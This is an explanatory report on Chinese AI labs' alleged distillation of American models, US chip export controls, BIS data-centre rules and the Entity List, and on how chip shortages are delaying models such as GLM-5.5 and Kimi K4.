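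K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more post-training, then did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated attacks. Moonshot therefore needed only three months to make large gains in at least one kind of hacking. Perhaps it used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a teacher model to supply the answer when a program can check whether an attack worked. UK AISI used different tests in the two rounds, and the later round did not repeat the Chrome exploits, on which K3 had done worst. K3's July scores are still compatible with distillation, but they are very weak evidence about whether it happened.

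### What Chinese documents show

On 17 November, Reuters published evidence that does not depend on claims by American companies. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies had developed software to automate it and hired specialists to prepare the training material.

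Some of the papers name their teacher models. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to organise such teams. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

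These papers show that Chinese researchers distil American models, an accusation the Commerce Ministry treated as baseless in July. But they concern small models and specialised skills, and often older teacher models such as GPT-4o, so they are much less useful for judging whether Moonshot could have built K3 without Claude. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

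Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough to run in factories, in line with its AI Plus plan, but the government documents contain no instruction to distil American models. This is compatible with the security agencies' suggestion that officials probably knew about the campaigns, but does not establish it. Reuters separately reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that military researchers had also trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

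### The White House's line and open models

The Trump administration objects only to some kinds of distillation. In his post about K3, Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation because it creates smaller and more efficient models. He condemned distillation that was large-scale, covert and aimed at stealing American technology. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, the administration in practice accepts small-scale or authorised distillation but treats industrial-scale distillation, done through fraudulent accounts or in breach of a company's terms, as theft.

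The distinction lets the administration punish a Chinese company without banning open-weight models, which many American start-ups use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that crossed that line. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

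It is less clear what should happen to a model once its weights are public. An American company that downloads K3 has not defrauded Anthropic, even if Moonshot did. If the company then trains a smaller model on K3's answers, that looks like legitimate distillation, although K3 may have learned some of those answers from Claude. The White House's distinction depends on how a developer got its data, which a user cannot learn by inspecting the weights.

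Zhipu's case suggests that adding Chinese labs to the Entity List would not stop Americans from using their models. Zhipu is on the list, yet Amazon sells access to its GLM-5.3. Axios reported that listing the labs would effectively cut off American access without a licence. To keep Americans from using a distilled model, the government would probably need a further measure, much closer to the ban on open models that the administration says it does not want.

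### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic took a position between the two in February, saying that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on American models. None of them offered a measurement of distillation's effect. A count of exchanges shows how much a lab collected, but not how much worse its model would have been without them.

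Cutting off the supply would be a better test. In October, Anthropic reported that, in early results, its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. If the Chinese labs depend heavily on Claude, models that they post-train after the change should fall further behind. K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4 came out too close to that announcement to be a fair test, because the labs could have trained them on answers collected before the safeguards.

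Models released in 2027 will be better evidence, though they may still be inconclusive. A lab that loses access to Claude could turn to another American model or to a strong Chinese one with open weights. On 16 November, the US government also announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, so a slowdown could result from those limits or from the loss of Claude.

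## What the American export controls restrict

The chip limits announced on 16 November 2026 were the latest in a series of American rules that began in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces them. The rules mostly apply to sellers, who need a licence before they send certain chips to Chinese companies. BIS has repeatedly changed which chips need a licence, how readily it grants one and, most recently, whether a Chinese company may rent chips it could not buy.

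### How BIS measures a chip and judges an application

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same.

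BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could split one powerful processor into several small ones that each fell below the TPP limit. A third measure, memory bandwidth, is the rate at which a chip can read its memory. It matters most when a trained model is answering questions, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly to produce each answer.

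Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more if its performance density is at least 5.92. The requirement also covers chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia's, which a Taiwanese company manufactures. It applies to exports to Macau and to every country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

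BIS reviews most of these applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses them unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Under the more lenient "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each application without that presumption.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. It restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. In March 2023 Nvidia introduced the H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Nvidia could legally sell it to China for about seven months. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

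The Bureau of Industry and Security said the 2022 rule aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Claims about DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models could not have influenced the rule, because neither company existed yet.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its connection-speed test with the TPP and density limits, which ended legal sales of the H800 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). BIS also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List and tightened its rules on chipmaking machines, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to build their own AI chips.

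DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had trained on chips that the 2022 rule allowed and the 2023 rule later banned. R1 was therefore better evidence of a gap in the 2022 rule than of a failure of the rule in force in January 2025, when many people took it as proof that the controls had failed.

By then Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP of about 2,400 was half the main limit, but it could read its memory faster than the much more powerful H100. This made the H20 poor for training but good for running reasoning models, which write long answers.

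On 30 January 2025 John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited DeepSeek's success as a reason for the White House to consider controls on the H20 chip. The day before, Howard Lutnick had told senators at his confirmation hearing as commerce secretary that China should "stop using our tools to compete with us".

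In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. In July the government reversed itself and promised licences. It began granting them in August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the sales.

Lutnick defended the reversal by describing the H20 as only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and saying he wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Beijing that week and called models from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies "world class". He was promoting the companies that would buy the H20, though the quality of DeepSeek's models had been a reason to stop selling the chip within the previous six months.

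### Case-by-case review for the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The rule that followed took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table shows how four chips compare with those limits.

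| Chip | TPP (approximate) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Review of direct sales from the US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The limits sit just above AMD's chip and well below Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, which includes the B200. An exporter also has to meet a long list of conditions, which appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026):

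- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the amount of that chip shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and keep banned companies from using the chips remotely.

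Under the volume cap, Nvidia could send China one H200 for every two it had shipped to American customers, so China could receive up to a third of the two countries' combined supply. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that exporters may count either chips or total computing performance. It also explains that the government collects its share through a 25% tariff on imported chips of this class, which the White House imposed the day before the rule took effect. Chips that stay in the country for most American uses are exempt, but chips bound for China incur the tariff because they have to enter the United States for testing.

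The relaxation covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip, and so does a dealer who wants to send one to China from a third country.

BIS justified the change in the rule as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, and it named no Chinese model. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that White House officials had been persuaded by the progress of Huawei's chips, which they thought already offered comparable performance when many worked together. If so, the main capability claim behind the rule was about Chinese hardware.

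In late January 2026 Moolenaar, one of the opponents, wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train efficiently on the H800, and that China's military had gone on to use DeepSeek's models. He cited the 2.788 million GPU hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 as a sign of how much the help had achieved, and asked for strict enforcement of the new conditions. He acknowledged that there had been no public sign of military use when Nvidia gave the help, so his example is a better argument against trusting a buyer's stated purpose than against Nvidia's conduct.

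### Chinese subsidiaries in other countries

Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is located. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS moved this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which left room for doubt about whether the older requirement still applied.

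In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that a seller needs a licence to supply these items to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, for example in Malaysia, and that this requirement had applied all along. BIS added that, until further notice, genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using the chips they already had.

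BIS presented the guidance as a clarification and did not link it to any Chinese model's progress. The guidance came after a year of uncertainty. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the delay in replacing the Biden rule let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

### Renting chips in overseas data centres

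A Chinese lab could also rent computing power instead of owning chips. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips legally and rent them to a company in Beijing. BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew the customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial training remained outside the rules.

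The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closed this route when it came into force on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect before the public had commented on it. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that they know will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Being aware of a high probability that this will happen counts as knowing, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

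"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million across all the chips involved. The threshold equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, with a combined TPP of about 32 million, so the same project in a rented data centre would now need a licence. With just under 12 million TPP of H800s, V3's main training run would take almost five months instead of the roughly eight weeks it took DeepSeek.

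The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. A Chinese company might still be able to rent an amount below the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres. This would help little with one large training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange results, but could be enough for experiments or for serving customers.

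BIS will review these applications case by case. It will therefore consider an application from a Malaysian data centre that wants to rent Blackwell chips to Moonshot more openly than one from a Malaysian subsidiary of Moonshot that wants to buy them. The outcomes will depend largely on how BIS uses this discretion.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than other countries to let chips leak to China. Companies with an American headquarters or parent do not need this licence if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This exemption does not cover the data-centre requirement, which would still apply to an American cloud company in Malaysia if it served Chinese customers above the threshold.

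The exemption from the data-centre rule covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show shoppers and social media users. It could help ByteDance and Alibaba but is of little use to the three labs, which sell language models. BIS may find the exemption hard to police, since a company could also use its recommender chips to train a chatbot.

| Who needs a licence | From when |
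|---|---|
| A supplier sending advanced chips to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies above the threshold | 19 November 2026 |
| A supplier sending advanced chips to one of the five countries, unless exempt | 19 November 2026 |
| A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the rule came out | Before the service starts |
| A data centre that was already serving them | 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect |

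Some shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period. An existing data centre that misses the February deadline may "face future export restrictions", which would stop it from adding or replacing American chips. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the industry will probably challenge the threshold. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to persuade a foreign factory that an advanced chip is not meant for AI.

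BIS argued that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models that would help to develop weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation. It also listed "algorithmic theft". The text uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order had required agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". The text covers ordinary AI chips and models, so the wording is not evidence that officials think Chinese labs are close to superintelligence.

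BIS's summary of the rule names no Chinese lab or model. But in July Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's most advanced chips in Thailand, and the rule covers both that practice and that country. Reuters links the rule to press reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling. It also links the rule to pressure on Lutnick after Huang resigned from Nvidia over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The administration issued the rule as Trump left for a meeting with Xi.

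The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

### The Entity List

The chip rules apply to all Chinese companies, while the Entity List names particular ones. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed company anything under BIS's control, including ordinary software and parts. A committee of officials from several departments adds companies to the list by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote, according to the Federal Register (2025).

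The committee added ten companies in the Zhipu group to the Entity List in January 2025 because their AI research was advancing China's military modernisation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025). The stated reason includes no estimate of how good Zhipu's models were. Zhipu replied that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would not greatly affect its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*.

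The listing has mattered more since the H200 rule. An exporter who wants case-by-case review must certify that the sale involves no banned company, and the buyer must keep such companies from using the chips remotely. Zhipu therefore cannot buy H200s or rent them from a Chinese cloud provider that imported them under the rule. The rule does not bar DeepSeek or Moonshot from doing either unless they are added to the list.

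The committee approved DeepSeek for listing in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the administration did not carry out the decision, to avoid friction with Beijing. Reuters revealed this on 17 June 2026. A listing normally follows the committee's approval (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The case against DeepSeek rested on a State Department official's allegation that it had supported China's military and intelligence services.

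China's foreign ministry responded that Washington was stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) also quotes Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor, as arguing that such lists had done little to slow Chinese technology and had encouraged companies to develop their own technology.

Kratsios wrote on 22 July that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He said this broke American export rules. Moonshot could not legally have bought GB300s without a licence, even through a foreign subsidiary, but renting them from a data centre in Thailand was generally lawful at the time. BIS took a stricter view of some earlier rentals in the November rule, but Morrison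 Foerster considers that view open to challenge.

BIS confirmed that week that it was formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were getting advanced American chips. An administration official told The Information that talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List were preliminary. The officials' concern followed K3's strong results, but no one can tell from a high score which chips a company used or how it obtained them. There have been no reports since then that BIS has published its findings or added Moonshot or DeepSeek to the Entity List.

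In late November, BIS instead added Megaspeed, a suspected middleman, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, so Nvidia and other American firms now need a licence to supply them (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). Licence applications face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not allege that Megaspeed had diverted any chips.

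### Beijing's limits on American chips

A Chinese lab may also need its own government's permission to buy an American chip. Chinese officials have mostly limited these purchases through private instructions to companies, so outsiders know about the limits from press reports and cannot check the exact terms.

Chinese officials began putting pressure on Nvidia and its Chinese customers soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to China again. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 could be tracked or switched off remotely, which Nvidia denied. In August officials asked companies to explain why they needed H20s when they could buy Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in September that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China. The newspaper also reported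 that officials had concluded that Chinese chips were now as good as the ones Nvidia was allowed to sell in China.

Washington had kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so a Chinese chip could match the Nvidia models permitted there and still be far behind Blackwell.

In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres with state funding. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The ban affected the three labs less directly than a ban on private purchases would have, but it guaranteed customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

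Beijing was less consistent about the H200. In January 2026 it reportedly told customs officers to block the chip. By the end of the month, Reuters reported that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and had conditionally approved purchases by DeepSeek. The chips may not have arrived, because the sellers also needed American licences. Either government may therefore be responsible when a Chinese lab is short of Nvidia chips.

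On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington announced the data-centre rule, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted alone on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China could respond by tightening limits on American chips, but that would hurt both Nvidia and the Chinese labs.

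## Whether chip controls slow the Chinese labs

Chinese labs have far less computing power than their American rivals, and the shortage probably slows them down. It is harder to say how much of the shortage the American controls cause, because the labs have also rented chips abroad, reportedly used smuggled ones and designed models that need less computing power. The newest evidence is that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is late and Moonshot's Kimi K4 may be too, which insiders blame on both the chip shortage and new defences against distillation.

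### What a shortage would look like

Having too few chips could hold a lab back in four ways, each with its own signs.

| Effect | Signs to look for |
|---|---|
| Smaller training runs | Models that know less about the world than American ones, even when they reason well |
| Fewer experiments | Researchers who wait for chips and prefer methods that others have already proved |
| Less capacity to serve users | Suspended sales, slow answers, higher prices at busy hours |
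| Later releases | Missed dates and longer intervals between models |

A lab that is short of chips can choose which work gets fewer of them. If it moves chips from serving customers to research, it may release a strong model on time and then be unable to serve everyone who wants it. A good benchmark score shows only that the lab had enough chips for the final training run, which is a small part of what a lab uses them for. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments.

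### Computing power in the two countries

Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, which they calculate by dividing a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. The measure ignores memory, so it undervalues chips such as the H20, which counts as only 0.15 of an H100.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total for all Chinese companies at about 2.8 million, slightly less than OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The table shows where that computing power comes from.

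| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

A colleague at ChinaTalk instead estimated how much computing power China's models need, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two did not compare figures until they had finished, though the colleague warned that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The figure for rented chips is the least certain. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million.

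Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excludes smuggled and rented chips and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk includes both and estimates about 14%. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records and Chinese production figures that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These figures age quickly because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

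None of these estimates covers DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu separately, but DeepSeek's spending can be roughly compared with OpenAI's. DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan on servers and chips in the first seven months of 2026, a rate of about $2.8 billion a year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly 18 times as much.

### Signs that the labs are short of chips

Liang Wenfeng said in his July 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. DeepSeek has since raised more than 150 billion yuan, so by 2026 it needed money too. But if Liang was right about chips, DeepSeek will have trouble buying computing power with that money.

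DeepSeek's research papers also mention a shortage of compute. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, the company wrote that the model's world knowledge was narrower than that of the leading closed models because it had used less training compute. The next model, V4, was still far behind Gemini on factual knowledge. One would expect these results from smaller training runs, but a lab also has an incentive to blame its chips rather than its researchers.

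The evidence that labs lack computing power for experiments is mostly testimony, such as Lin Junyang's complaint that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power at Alibaba. There is more evidence that labs lack the capacity to serve users. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to save computing power for existing ones, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report. DeepSeek's higher prices for busy hours suggest the same problem. These episodes show a shortage, but they don't show that export controls caused it, since a sudden rush of customers can overload any company.

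### The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported that Zhipu and Moonshot faced delays, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. The Business Times carried the report as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. That would push Kimi K4 to about mid-2027.

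The sources gave different causes for different parts of the delay.

| Delay | Cause given | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses its November date | Partly the defences against distillation | Has happened |
| GLM-5.5 slips from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later | The new rule on overseas data centres | Forecast |
| Moonshot's work slows | The defences against distillation | Has happened, by an unstated amount |
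| Kimi K4 slips to mid-2027 | Complete loss of overseas computing power | Forecast, if access ends |

The sources attribute the delays so far to distillation defences and future delays to chips. The dates support this, since the data-centre rule came too late in November to explain much of a missed November release, and existing centres have until February to comply. Older chip controls may still have contributed to the delay, because GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of GLM-5.4.

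The forecast for Kimi K4 needs two qualifications. The rule still allows some overseas access, because BIS can grant licences and Chinese companies can rent small amounts of computing power without one. The six-month interval also depends on which models count as major. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, so if K4 came out in mid-2027, the interval between whole-numbered models would still be about a year.

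Still, the rule has already changed Moonshot's behaviour. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre the week BIS announced the rule. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also stepped up its search for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It also says Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy.

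A shortage of chips and the loss of Claude's answers probably make each other worse. A lab that can no longer collect good answers from Claude has to produce more of its own training examples by letting its model attempt each task many times, which takes chips. A lab with fewer chips has more to gain from a stronger model's answers.

### Getting more from each chip

K3 shows how a lab can economise on calculation. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it runs only a small part of itself for each token. In 92 of its 93 layers, the main processing is divided among 896 small networks called experts. A token passes through such a layer in three steps:

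1. A component called the router gives every expert a score for that token.
2. The layer runs the 16 experts with the highest scores, along with two shared experts that process every token.
3. The layer combines their outputs and passes the result on.

The 16 chosen experts are 1.8% of the 896, but K3 uses 3.7% of its parameters for each token (104 billion of 2.8 trillion) because the shared experts and the attention mechanism are always active. A model of the same size that used every parameter would need about 27 times as much calculation per token.

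This design reduces computation much more than it reduces memory use. Any of the experts may be needed for the next token, so all 2.8 trillion parameters have to be kept in memory. Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights stored in four bits each, but the full set still takes up at least 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about ten H200s. Mixture-of-experts therefore helps a lab that is short of processing speed more than one that is short of fast memory. The first controls targeted processing speed, and BIS has also restricted fast memory since December 2024.

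Moonshot also says that K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of training as K2's, and that a new form of attention lets the model generate text up to 6.3 times faster when handling a million tokens. SemiAnalysis lists both of Moonshot's figures.

Opponents of the controls see such designs as a sign that scarcity made Chinese engineers better. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also links the changing supply of chips to new training techniques, cheaper models and the growth of open releases. Scarcity probably encouraged this work but did not start it, since Google researchers described a large mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, five years before the first controls. Published methods also don't give China a lasting advantage, because an American lab can apply them to many more chips.

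### Huawei's chips

Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one on them. During training, thousands of chips have to exchange results for weeks, and one faulty part can stop the run. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It expects labs to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they can use Chinese ones at a higher cost.

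The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, failed to solve the technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. SemiAnalysis also attributed a delay in DeepSeek's next model to Huawei chips, and said DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware.

By Huawei's specifications, the 16,000 Ascend 950s it set aside for DeepSeek in 2026 have about four times the computing power of the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. V4-Pro needed about three times as much calculation as V3, so in theory DeepSeek could train a model of V4-Pro's size on the new chips in about six weeks. This assumes that the Huawei chips run as efficiently as Nvidia's, which is the main thing DeepSeek would have to prove.

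Zhipu has a stronger reason to use Chinese chips, because the Entity List cuts it off from American ones. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. This shows that a complete training run on Huawei hardware is possible, but not that a flagship model could be trained that way, since GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters and GLM-5.4 has 750 billion.

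In July, Bloomberg reported that Zhipu had built a one-gigawatt data centre using only Chinese chips. Zhipu's shares rose 37% (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*). But Zhipu had switched on only part of the site, and 凤凰网科技 describes its computing power as several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Ten thousand of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs equal about 7,700 H100s. A full gigawatt of Huawei chips would equal more than 450,000 H100s, about half of ChinaTalk's estimate of all Chinese-made computing power.

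That calculation uses Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia as a guide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, which would be a larger achievement than Zhipu's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats this claim as unverified.

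Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, which works only if it can make enough. Each Ascend 910C has a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, but Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 of them, five times as many chips as the comparable Nvidia system. This makes the whole system almost twice as fast as Nvidia's, according to SemiAnalysis.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Without foreign memory, Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

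The controls have helped Huawei inside China, as Nvidia warned they would. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's main source of new AI computing power after legal sales of Nvidia's H20 stopped, at least by the chips' rated speed. The production figures do not support a Huawei executive's 2025 claim, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs.

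### Rented and smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's largest category is chips rented abroad. Reuters reported that Moonshot trains on such chips, and *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that they were crucial to the development of K3. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the same building.

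Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot had begun asking European cloud companies about Nvidia chips before the November rule. Moonshot mainly wanted capacity to serve users but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

In his July post, Kratsios alleged separately that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and that it had used GB300s in Thailand. Quartz merged the two allegations, writing that Moonshot had acquired the servers in Thailand. The Information's report makes it more plausible that Moonshot trained K3 on foreign chips, but it does not show that the company bought banned servers. Kratsios released no documents, and Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, Nvidia's chief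 executive disagreed with Kratsios.

In November, Bloomberg found documents describing a different deal. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reports that Moonshot apparently agreed in August to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The servers' owner, a self-described drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and denies any relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

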